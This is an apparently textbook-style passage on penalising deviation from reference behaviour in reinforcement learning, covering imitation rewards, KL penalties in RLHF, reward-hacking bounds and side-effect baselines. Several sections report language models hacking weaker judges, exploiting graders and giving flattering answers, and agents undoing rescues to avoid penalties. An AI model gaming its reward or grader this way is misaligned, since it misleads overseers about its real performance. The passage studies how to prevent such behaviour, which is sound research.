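The small phone agent in the last example did better with a slight penalty for drifting from its earlier behaviour, because its reward counted only matches with a recording. Most task rewards are incomplete in some way. A lasting penalty can be right if staying close to the reference supplies something the task reward lacks.

### What a task reward leaves out

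Suppose the warehouse robot's reward counts only arrival and time. Its designer also wants it to avoid startling people and to keep out of an aisle when someone is up a ladder there, but hasn't written these preferences down and couldn't list them all. An experienced forklift driver's usual route already respects many of them, so a penalty for leaving that route adds those preferences to the reward without anyone having to specify them.

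The argument for staying close to a reference is strongest for natural movement, which people recognise easily but can't define. Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) point out in *DeepMimic* that simulated characters rewarded only for moving forward often develop lopsided gaits and wave their limbs about. Designers have added penalties for effort and hard impacts, but these take considerable insight to devise and often help only modestly, whereas a recording of a person walking contains the whole gait.

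The standard textbooks give the opposite advice. Knox and colleagues quote Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, which recommends rewarding "what one actually wants to be achieved in the environment" rather than how the designer thinks the agent should behave. Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook agrees, and adds that knowledge about good behaviour belongs in the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates. Knox and colleagues shorten the rule to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them" and want designers to justify any exception.

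The rule's remedy for an incomplete reward is to add the missing outcome. This works for measurable outcomes, such as a collision or tyre wear. It works less well for wishes that nobody has thought of, or for qualities like natural movement that have no accepted formula. In some tasks, such as a dance, staying close to the reference is itself part of the desired outcome.

A second objection is that staying close to the reference reproduces its accidents as well as the behaviour it was meant to show. If the forklift driver swerved round a spilled box on the day of the recording, the penalty favours the same swerve every day afterwards. Peng and colleagues trained a simulated Atlas, a humanoid robot, to climb stairs using a recording of someone walking on flat ground. It climbed them, but with an awkward gait, which they suspect was partly due to the unsuitable recording.

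### A pitch and a kick

*DeepMimic* offers a good test of both arguments, because its experiments removed the imitation reward and the task reward in turn. The full reward at each step was

$$r_t = 0.7\,r_t^I + 0.3\,r_t^G,$$

where $r_t^I$ measures closeness to a recorded movement and $r_t^G$ measures success at a task. The imitation part was

$$r_t^I = 0.65\,r_t^p + 0.1\,r_t^v + 0.15\,r_t^e + 0.1\,r_t^c,$$

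with terms for the joints' orientations, the joints' speeds, the positions of the hands and feet, and the centre of mass. Each term is the exponential of a negative squared error, and the comparison is time-indexed.

In one task, a humanoid had to hit a randomly placed target with a spinning kick. In the other, it had to throw a ball at a target 2.5 to 3.5 metres away, using a recorded baseball pitch as its reference. The task reward was $\exp(-4d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance in metres from the foot or ball to the target, until a hit, after which the reward stayed at 1. Peng and colleagues tested each policy on 100 attempts.

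| Task | Both rewards | Imitation only | Task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning kick | 99% | 19% | 55% |
| Baseball pitch | 75% | 5% | 93% |

Imitation alone did badly because the target moved, and the fixed recording contained a good pitch but no information about where to aim.

In *DeepMimic*, a character trained to hit a target with a ball succeeded most often with the task reward alone, but it ran at the target holding the ball. Adding the imitation reward lowered the success rate by 18 percentage points, to 75%, which is a loss if the designer only wants the ball to reach the target. For animation, which is the paper's subject, the policy trained with the imitation reward was still better, because an animator who asks for a pitch would reject the running character however often it hit the target.

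The designers could have ruled out the running with an outcome-based reward that required the character to stay behind a line. Requiring the ball to leave the hand would not have been enough, because the simulation released it at a fixed time anyway. With the line, the character would have had to throw, though perhaps not in a way that looked like a pitch. Rewarding closeness to the recording called for both a throw and a pitching motion.

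The reward was weighted strongly towards style. A character that earned the full task reward and no imitation reward would average 0.3 per step. When Peng and colleagues trained a character only to imitate the pitch, it earned 78.5% of the maximum imitation reward, which would give about 0.55 per step under these weights even if every ball missed. The weights suit an animator, but would be wrong for someone who mainly wanted the ball to hit the target.

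Adding the imitation reward made the kicking character hit the target more often than training on the task alone. The character trained on the task alone probably failed to learn, since hitting the target more often would have increased its reward. The recording therefore helped the character learn, but the experiment doesn't show whether the imitation reward was still needed once the character could kick.

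The imitation reward also allowed the policy to aim its kicks. Moving one foot 0.2 metres away from the recording lowers the hand-and-foot term from 1 to 0.20 and the total reward by 0.084 per step. The changed joint angles lower it slightly more. The kick departs from the recording only briefly, but after a hit the policy receives the full task reward at every step until the target is reset.

Even where style is the goal, the closeness score may be high when the essential part of a movement is missing. In one version of the backflip training, every episode began at the start of the recording, and the character made a small backward hop instead of learning to flip. It still earned 0.730 of the maximum imitation reward, against 0.791 for the full method, so someone had to watch the movement to notice the difference.

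### Penalising distance from a policy

The other reason for a lasting penalty is to restrain an agent whose reward may be faulty. This is common with language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. The language model then learns to give answers that the reward model predicts people will prefer. These predictions are least reliable for answers unlike the ones people compared, so designers penalise the language model for moving away from its original behaviour.

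The reference here is a policy, and the usual measure of distance from it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)},$$

where $y$ ranges over the possible outputs. Suppose the reference policy passes a pillar on the left 90% of the time and on the right 10%. A new policy that chooses each side half the time has a divergence of $0.5\log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\log(0.5/0.1)$, or about 0.51. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and infinite if the new one ever does something the reference never does.

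With a penalty weight $\beta$, the objective can be rearranged as

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}.$$

Let $Z$ be the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$ over all outputs, and define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

The objective then equals $\beta\log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is at most zero, with equality only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is optimal. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same derivation for whole trajectories.

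If passing the pillar on the right earns a reward of 1 and passing on the left earns 0, the optimal policy goes right 23% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 86% of the time with $\beta = 0.25$. The optimal policy reweights the reference's probabilities according to the reward, and a smaller $\beta$ gives the reward more influence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the reference as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check of the answer.

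### When a squared distance is a KL penalty

A squared deviation penalty can be a special case of this one. Take the robot that chooses where to stop along a shelf, with a task reward of $-(x-10)^2$ and a reference of 6. Suppose the reference policy scatters its stops around 6 in a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. If the new policy has the same spread around some other point $m$, the KL divergence is exactly $(m-6)^2/(2\sigma^2)$. A KL penalty with weight $\beta$ is then a squared penalty with weight

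$$\lambda = \frac{\beta}{2\sigma^2}.$$

With $\beta = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$, $\lambda$ is 1 and the best centre is 8, the same stopping point as before. If the new policy can also change its spread, the best centre is still 8, but its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.71. A squared penalty on each stop, with no KL term, would make the robot stop at exactly 8 every time.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Policy Gradient*, explain the difference by splitting the KL penalty into two terms. The first, $\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, rewards actions that are likely under the reference, and with a Gaussian reference it is a squared penalty plus a constant. The second, $-\beta\log\pi$, rewards varied behaviour, which a plain deviation penalty doesn't do.

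The equivalence also holds for movement over time. In *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning*, Passaro, Ruscio and colleagues (2026) study image generators that turn random noise into a picture by following a learned velocity. If $\sigma_t$ is the amount of noise at time $t$, weighting the squared gap between the new and original velocities by $2/\sigma_t^2$ gives a penalty equal to the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole paths. Their practical method weights the gap equally at every noise level it samples, so it does not match the KL penalty exactly.

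The formula for $\lambda$ also suggests that a deviation penalty should be weighted more heavily where good behaviour varies less. If twenty recordings of a button press agree to within 1 centimetre at the button but scatter by 10 centimetres on the way there, a squared error at the button should count 100 times as much as one along the way. A robot that copies everything except the press would then be penalised far more than one that takes a slightly different path to the button.

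### One path or many

A reference policy can represent several good routes, while a reference path represents only one. Suppose good drivers split evenly between passing the box in the road on the left and on the right, except for one in a million who hits it. The KL penalty towards their combined behaviour is $\beta\log 2$, or $0.69\beta$, for always passing on the left, and $13.8\beta$ for always hitting the box. But the average squared distance from the same drivers' paths was lower for hitting the box than for passing on either side. A reference policy can also specify how to recover after a disturbance, which a path does not.

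It is hard to get a reference policy that is reliable everywhere. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) warns that when designers fit the reference policy to expert demonstrations, the KL penalty can make learning slow, unstable and suboptimal. The formula for $\lambda$ shows one way this could happen. If the fitted policy is far too certain in situations the experts never visited, $\sigma$ is tiny there and the penalty becomes very large.

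*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows how a KL penalty can be too weak when the reference policy has learned to imitate a trusted person. In an unfamiliar situation, the imitator can't rule out actions that the person would never take, so the penalty for them may be small. The paper proposes a pessimistic imitator, which gives an action substantial probability only if all the plausible models of the person do. This discourages anything the person might never do, not just what the person is known never to do. Sometimes no action meets the condition, and the agent has to ask a human for help.

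Staying close to a policy may also fail to preserve what was good about it. But Wang and colleagues show that a KL penalty of the right weight is equivalent to adding the old policy's unwritten reward to the new one, if the old policy was optimal for that reward and kept its behaviour suitably varied. This is the most precise version of the claim that staying close to a policy conveys goals nobody wrote down.

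They also tested it on simulated robots that had already learned one task and then received an additional reward. A four-legged robot got a bonus for moving sideways. With the KL penalty, its score on the original task fell from 4,581 to 369, and its total score fell from 4,875 to 4,019. A robot trained explicitly on both rewards reached a total of 6,185. Explicit training also had the highest total on the other two robots, though the margin on one was negligible. Wang and colleagues attribute the KL penalty's failures to old policies that did not meet the theory's assumptions. A designer who can write down the old goal should therefore include it in the reward.

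### Proxies that work only near familiar behaviour

Penalising deviation makes most sense when the designer has reason to trust the reward near familiar behaviour but not elsewhere. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, built a definition of reward hacking on this idea. They start with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

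Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, almost any deviation penalty is hackable. Under the newer definition, a mediocre policy isn't hacking if it still beats the base policy. The car that parked on a slip road to raise the average speed counts as hacking under both. Among human drivers, faster traffic is correlated with shorter journeys, but human drivers almost never park on slip roads, so we can't infer from the correlation what happens when a car does.

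Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound on how much true reward training can lose. It uses the occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$, which is the share of discounted time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. The distance between two occupancy measures is the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\mathrm{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\mathrm{base}}(s,a)} - 1\right].$$

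Let $\Delta$ be the improvement over the base policy in true reward and $\tilde\Delta$ the improvement in the proxy, each in units of its standard deviation under the base policy. If the new policy never does anything the base policy never does, then

$$\Delta \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde\Delta - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

With $r = 0.8$, a proxy improvement of 1 and a $\chi^2$ divergence of 1, the true reward must improve by at least 0.5. If the divergence is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. One way to apply the bound is to penalise $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ with a weight proportional to $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, so that a better proxy needs a smaller penalty. The designer can only estimate $r$, because the true reward is unknown.

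Comparing how often the two policies visit each state can catch failures that comparing their actions would miss. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. One policy gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, so its actions looked similar, but over time the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. A deviation penalty based on states would also detect this if the reference included glucose.

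Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on flawed proxy rewards in five environments. The table shows the true reward in four of them. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Epidemic | Glucose | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
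| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as on actions |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

Every penalty prevented the worst outcomes. Only the occupancy penalty clearly improved on the base policy for glucose and the epidemic, and for the epidemic it still fell far short of training on the true reward. The two kinds of comparison are equivalent for the language model because each episode ends after one answer.

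The figures are medians over five runs, using the best-performing weight for each penalty. A designer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't choose the weight that way. The occupancy penalties seemed to work over a wider range of weights, but they are harder to compute and need an extra network to estimate the divergence.

### Rare and enormous errors

KL divergence can put too small a penalty on behaviour that is rare under the base policy, because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. Suppose the base policy does something one time in a million and the new policy does it 1% of the time. The KL divergence is about 0.08, while the chi-squared divergence is about 100.

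*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how badly a KL penalty can fail. The proxy reward is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. In that case, the proxy reward can rise without limit while the KL divergence from the base policy shrinks towards zero and the true value stays at about the base policy's level.

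Suppose some output has an error of a million, and the base policy produces it with probability $10^{-18}$, one over the cube of the error. A new policy that produces it once in 10,000 times gains 100 in average proxy reward at a KL divergence of only about 0.003. It otherwise behaves like the base policy, so it is no more useful. With a light-tailed error, the base probability would be more like $e^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, and the same gain would require a divergence of about 100.

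The chi-squared divergence in the heavy-tailed case is about $10^{10}$, so penalising it would prevent the change. More generally, the average error can rise by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times the error's standard deviation under the base policy. This bound gives no protection if that standard deviation is infinite, as it is for the heaviest tails.

Kwa and colleagues prove that the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as the penalty weight approaches zero, provided that the true value has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value. They acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice.

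They also looked for heavy tails in two language reward models. The sampled scores mostly looked light-tailed, although those for one set of random text were ambiguous. They then searched for text with an unusually high score. A policy that used the best text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in reward, so this failure is unlikely with those two models. Even with heavy tails, training may not find the harmful low-divergence policy, and capping the reward would remove the problem.

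### How much restraint costs

Recent experiments have not found a KL penalty weight that reliably stops reward hacking while preserving the benefit of training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a language model to satisfy a weaker judge model, then scored the results with a stronger one. The model hacked the weaker judge about as much with KL weights from 0.001 to 0.1 as it did with no penalty.

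One possible reason, suggested by the formula for the optimal policy, is that a KL penalty is a weak defence against faults the reference policy already shows occasionally. If the original model gives a certain kind of flattering answer once in a thousand times, always giving it incurs a penalty of $\beta\log 1000$, or about $6.9\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this is 0.69, so the penalty won't prevent the flattery if it raises the judge's score by more than that.

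In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a language model trained without a KL penalty exploited its grader in up to 49.8% of its answers. A strong enough penalty reduced the rate to zero, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's, so most of the benefit of training was lost. The paper's alternative trains the model under a non-default prompt and penalises changes only in how it responds to its default prompt. This suppressed the exploitation and kept the gain in accuracy.

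*GARDO* (2025) describes the same trade-off for image generators. The reference model is usually not very good at the task, so penalising deviation from it slows improvement. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) instead allows training to change the network only in directions found in trusted training, which substantially delayed reward hacking. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that some recent projects omit the KL penalty.

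### Leaving the rest of the world alone

Another kind of lasting penalty applies to the agent's effects on its surroundings. A robot that carries a box across a room shouldn't knock over a vase on the way, but no designer can list every object it should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe a general remedy that penalises the difference between the actual state of the world and a baseline state. This is the same penalised objective, with the baseline in place of the reference trajectory. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the baseline is usually the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing.

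The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state, but this can cause interference. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a conveyor belt carrying a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored. To avoid a penalty for this change, the agent takes the dish off the belt.

If the baseline is instead what would have happened without the agent, the customer eats the sushi in the baseline too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can cause offsetting. In a second example, a vase is about to fall off the end of a conveyor belt and break, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for rescuing it. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every step after the rescue. The agent's best policy is to take the vase off the belt, collect the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt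 so that it breaks.

A third baseline, stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment only. It penalises the agent for the rescue once, and the agent gains nothing by undoing it. To catch delayed effects, such as putting a vase on a belt that will later drop it, the method also simulates what would happen if the agent did nothing after each action. In small grid tests, stepwise inaction avoided both interference and offsetting.

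Undoing an effect can also be the right thing to do. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), an agent has to open a door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise method penalises the agent when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to close the door. If the baseline is instead a world where the agent never left home, the vase is intact in the baseline, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

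The penalty should not reward the agent for undoing its effect in the rescued vase example, but it should in the open door example. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) concludes that no existing baseline handles both. The two examples differ in what people want, which a comparison with inaction does not capture.

Doing nothing is not always safe either, since it would crash a car on a winding road. In the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues point out that a stepwise penalty would not penalise spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would spill it anyway. They suggest following the road as a better baseline, which brings back the problem of choosing a reference trajectory.

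The choice of deviation measure matters here as much as it does for paths. One natural measure is how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is no larger than for breaking one. In another test, a box blocked the agent's way, and any push was irreversible. With this measure, the agent pushed the box permanently into a corner because that was quickest. Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, averages how much harder each state has become to reach. With that measure, the agent pushed the box sideways, where it could still be moved.

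Side-effect penalties can also discourage useful work. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that do favours for one another, some of which harm a team that isn't present. Penalising that harm reduced the share of risky favours that caused it from 43.9% to 24.1%. But agents also granted a smaller share of requests, down from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents who asked for help fell by the same amount. The paper also tested automatic reports of errors caused by earlier actions, and the results suggest that these reports can help agents keep granting favours while choosing safer ways to do them.

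## Ways to use a reference without tying the agent to it

A reference can still help when closeness to it isn't valued for its own sake. Potential-based shaping and explicit shaping use it without changing the best policy. Other methods loosen the penalty, withdraw it during training or limit the harm it can do. Some leave the reward alone and give the agent the reference in another form.

### A tolerance band

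The mildest change is to leave small deviations unpenalised. The penalty becomes $\lambda \max(0, d - \varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance from the reference that incurs no penalty. On the grid, with $\varepsilon$ equal to one square, the compromise route incurs no penalty, and the straight route exceeds $\varepsilon$ by one square at three of its steps. The total to minimise is then $6 + 3\lambda$ for the straight route, 8 for the compromise and 10 for the reference. The straight route is best when $\lambda$ is below 2/3, the compromise is best when it is above 2/3, and the reference is never best. With $\varepsilon$ equal to two squares, the straight route is best at every weight.

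If the best policy for the task never leaves the band, its total deviation is zero. By the bound given earlier, the penalty then can't reduce task reward, however large $\lambda$ is. To rely on this, the designer has to know roughly how far good behaviour departs from the reference. A 1-metre band leaves room to swerve round a pallet but not to go round a rack.

When the task optimum lies outside the band, the agent tends to settle at the band's edge. The robot that chooses where to stop along a shelf, with a task optimum of 10 and a reference of 6, stops at 7 if $\varepsilon$ is 1 and the weight is at least 6. This is a problem if the edge is next to a hazard. The penalty also gives no guidance inside the band, which was the suspected weakness of Jaritz and colleagues' penalty for leaving the road.

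In *Learning and Exploring Motor Skills with Spacetime Bounds*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2021) gave simulated characters a reward of 1 for every step inside a band around the recorded motion, and ended the episode as soon as they left it. The band was loose, allowing the centre of mass to be 0.2 metres from the recording in each direction, the joints to be about 40° off, and the hands and feet to be half a metre out of place.

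Characters trained this way needed fewer practice steps than *DeepMimic*'s for six of eight skills (4 million instead of 24 million for walking), but more for a jump and a backflip. Ma and colleagues also added the recorded joint angles to the character's commands and chose starting states differently, so the band was not the only difference.

In a closer comparison, Ma and colleagues kept the rest of their method but replaced the band with an imitation reward. The character then failed to learn the two full-turn jumps in a break dance. They explain that an agent rewarded for tracking will sacrifice the hardest moments of a motion to survive longer. With the band, missing those jumps ended the episode, and the character learned them.

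The band also made it easier to combine imitation with other aims. Ma and colleagues tried to change the style of a cartwheel and a dance by rewarding more or less energetic movement alongside the imitation reward. Low weights on the new reward had no visible effect, and high weights mostly made the skill fail. With the band added, the characters learned stylised versions at every weight tested. The effect of the band's width depended on the skill. A cartwheel allows little variation, so a loose band hardly affected it, but a very tight one made training fail. A looser band made walking more relaxed.

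Hard limits are still in use. The *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a humanoid whose training episode ends if its pelvis drifts more than 0.25 metres from the reference, or if any one of five body parts (the pelvis, both ankles and both wrists) is more than 0.25 metres too high or too low.

Other recent systems vary how strictly they compare the robot with its reference. *HuMI* (2026) concerns humanoids that handle objects, for which the usual tracking errors of 4 to 6 centimetres are too large. Tightening the tolerance for the hands made the robot less stable, so the method demands accuracy when the hands move slowly and relaxes it as they speed up. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) lowers the weight on tracking wherever the reference pose is itself unstable. This gives the robot more freedom to keep its balance, but the reward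 still doesn't capture what the motion is for. Bora's humanoid, for example, would have been rewarded even less for lifting its foot.

### Fading the penalty

If the penalty is only an aid to learning, the designer can reduce its weight to zero during training. The final objective is then the task reward alone, so its best policies are the ones the designer wants. Whether the agent finds one depends on what it can still learn once the weight has fallen.

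For the robot with a pallet blocking its path, the best policy is to wait while the weight is above 1/3. Once the weight drops below that, the detour is better, but a robot that waits still gets 0 in every episode. It has to get past the pallet and reach the goal by chance, which may never happen if training has made its behaviour nearly deterministic by then. The robot at the shelf doesn't have this problem, because its task reward rises steadily from 6 to 10.

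*EaDex* (2026) tests fading in a controlled comparison on nine robot-hand tasks. Both versions used the same noisy demonstrations, rewards and amount of training. The average success rate was 23.5% when the two rewards for resembling the demonstrations had fixed weights, and 36.5% when those weights fell as the hand learned to make stable contact with objects. Fading helped, but the agent still failed nearly two thirds of the time, so it probably had not reached the task optimum.

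*UniBYD* (2025) ties the imitation weight to the agent's success rate, so the weight does not fall while the agent is still doing badly. The weight ends at a small minimum instead of zero. This rule suits a reference that leads to success, but with the blocked path the weight would stay high, because the penalty would keep the robot from succeeding.

Designers who want accurate tracking use the opposite schedule, tightening the tolerance for error during training. *Make Tracking Easy* does this by narrowing its exponential reward, partly because each motion in a large collection gets less practice than it would if trained alone.

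### Making task performance a constraint

Instead of choosing a weight and hoping that the task doesn't suffer, a designer can set a minimum for task performance. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2024), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, proposed a method of this kind called HEPO, short for heuristic-enhanced policy optimisation. A heuristic reward is any reward that encodes ideas about how to do the task, so a deviation penalty is one example. Let $H(\pi)$ be the expected return from the heuristic reward and $\pi_H$ a policy trained on that reward alone. HEPO looks for

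$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) + H(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_H).$$

The agent may use the heuristic as long as it does the task at least as well as an agent that cares about nothing else. To solve this, HEPO attaches a multiplier $\alpha$ to the constraint:

$$\min_{\alpha \ge 0}\,\max_\pi\; J(\pi) + H(\pi) + \alpha\big(J(\pi) - J(\pi_H)\big).$$

For a fixed $\alpha$, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of $(1+\alpha)r + h$ at each step, where $r$ is the task reward and $h$ the heuristic one. $\alpha$ rises when the agent does worse at the task than $\pi_H$, which gives the task reward more weight, and falls when the agent does better. HEPO trains both policies at once, and each collects half of the experience but learns from all of it.

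With perfect learning, the constraint would be redundant. If $\pi$ maximises $J + H$, then $J(\pi) + H(\pi) \ge J(\pi_H) + H(\pi_H)$. Since $\pi_H$ maximises $H$, we also have $H(\pi_H) \ge H(\pi)$, so $J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_H)$. The constraint therefore matters only while learning is incomplete, which is the situation Lee and colleagues designed it for. It doesn't correct an overly heavy penalty. On the grid with a squared penalty and $\lambda = 0.5$, the 10-step reference maximises $J + H$ and satisfies the constraint, so nothing in HEPO favours the 6-step route. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to reach the task optimum.

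They tested it on 29 simulated tasks, mostly manipulation with two robot hands, with five training runs for each. The scores below are task returns, scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and a policy trained on the heuristic alone gets about 1. Each score is the average of the middle half of the runs.

| Training objective | Score |
|---|---|
| HEPO | 1.13 |
| Heuristic reward only | 0.98 |
| Task and heuristic rewards, fixed weight | 0.84 |
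| Task and heuristic rewards, scheduled weight | 0.70 |
| Constraint to beat a policy trained on the task reward | 0.27 |
| Task reward only | 0.17 |
| Heuristic reward used as a potential | 0.02 |

HEPO had a 62% chance of beating training on the heuristic alone. The scheduled weight scored low, which shows that fading doesn't always help. The bottom row shows that keeping the optimum unchanged may help little when training is limited, but it isn't a fair test of distance potentials because the potential was the heuristic reward itself. If a heuristic already rewards speed, for example, using it as a potential would reward only changes in speed.

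Twelve graduate students then wrote heuristic rewards for a robot arm that had to open a cabinet. Across all twelve, HEPO scored 0.94 and training on the heuristic alone scored 0.44. Two of the heuristics had a sign error that rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet, and HEPO scored zero with both. The constraint did not help in those cases, because an arm that never opens the cabinet does as well as the policy it has to match. These heuristics combined many terms, so the results may not carry over to a plain deviation penalty.

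*Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for designers who want the agent to stay close to a reference, but only if task performance doesn't fall too far. The method maximises resemblance to a demonstration, provided that the task return stays above a set fraction of the best the agent has achieved. The agent first trains on the task alone to establish that best value, which the program raises whenever the agent beats it.

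With this method, the designer states the acceptable loss in units of the task and doesn't have to work out a weight. On the grid, a limit of 8 steps selects the compromise and a limit of 10 selects the reference. Setting the limit as a fraction of the best return only makes sense when returns are positive. The best return on the grid is −6, and 90% of that is −5.4, which no route can reach.

Wen and colleagues trained a simulated arm to reach a target, using a demonstration that wove from side to side. With the fraction at 1.0 the arm did not follow the demonstration, at 0.9 it adopted some of the weaving, and at 0.8 it copied the demonstration while still meeting the task requirement. They also trained a humanoid on stairs and stepping stones with recordings from flat ground. When imitation had a fixed half of the total weight, the robot closely resembled the recordings but couldn't do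 the task. The constrained robot did about as well on the task as one trained on the task alone, and moved more like the recordings.

On a real four-legged robot, the constrained policy used 1,143 joules per run, compared with 1,337 for the task-only policy. The standard deviations were about 450 and 515 joules over eight rounds, so the saving is uncertain. The method also guarantees only a fraction of the agent's best performance in the first phase of training, so if the agent learns the task badly on its own, the guaranteed performance is poor too.

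### Showing the agent the reference

The agent can also receive the reference as an observation, with a reward that doesn't depend on following it. Since the agent can ignore the extra input, the best achievable task return can't fall.

*D-Shape* (Wang, Warnell and Stone, 2023) gave an agent the next state of a single demonstration as a goal and used the distance to that goal as a potential. It also relabelled each episode's steps afterwards as if the states the agent reached had been its goals, so the agent got useful practice at reaching goals even when it missed the demonstrated ones.

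The paper proves that showing the agent a goal does not change the best policy for the task. The task reward is the same whichever goal the agent sees, so the best actions in a given state are also the same. The proof assumes that each new goal depends only on the previous state, goal and action, which is only approximately true of the relabelled goals.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on open grids of up to 30 by 30 squares, with 30 runs for each setting. Some demonstrations ended between 2 and 12 squares from the true goal. The agent learned the shortest route with all of them, and did so faster than an agent with a plain distance penalty. Most of the improvement came from the potential, and the rest came from the relabelling. Showing the agent its goals without either of these did no better than ordinary learning. This isn't surprising, because the demonstration was the same in every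 episode and the agent could learn the grid without it.

An observed path should be more useful when the surroundings change from one episode to the next. In *Path-conditioned Reinforcement Learning-based Local Planning for Long-Range Navigation*, Haro, Richter and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to cross unfamiliar terrain using a depth camera and a path of 15 waypoints. The reward covers reaching the goal, moving smoothly and avoiding collisions, and has no term for following the path. If the robot's position along the path jumps forward by more than a threshold in one step, it also receives a shortcut bonus equal to the jump.

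In 2,250 test episodes, a robot without a path succeeded 83% of the time. With the best path available, the new robot succeeded 87% of the time and took shorter routes. With bad paths, which were 1.25 to 3.33 times as long as necessary and had waypoints displaced by up to 2 metres, it succeeded 83% of the time, so a bad path did almost no harm compared with having no path.

Haro and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the method missing and tested them all on bad paths. The table gives their success rates by the length of the best route.

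| Detours in training | Noise in training | Shortcut bonus | Under 10 m | 30–40 m | 60–70 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 63% | 25% | 5% |
| yes | no | no | 54% | 41% | 28% |
| yes | no | yes | 29% | 24% | 18% |
| yes | yes | no | 92% | 82% | 54% |
| yes | yes | yes | 89% | 82% | 70% |

The robot in the first row followed its path rigidly even though it got no reward for doing so. Every path it saw in training was the best one, so following the path was always right. Removing the deviation penalty is therefore not enough to make an agent independent of its reference, and the agent also has to be trained with bad references. Adding noise to the waypoints made by far the largest difference, while the shortcut bonus helped only on the longest routes.

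The bonus may have a loophole, because the formula doesn't subtract it when the robot returns. Where two stretches of a path run close together, a robot could step across to collect the bonus, step back and repeat, much as Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle earned reward by circling. Haro and colleagues don't describe any such behaviour, but a potential based on position along the path would rule it out.

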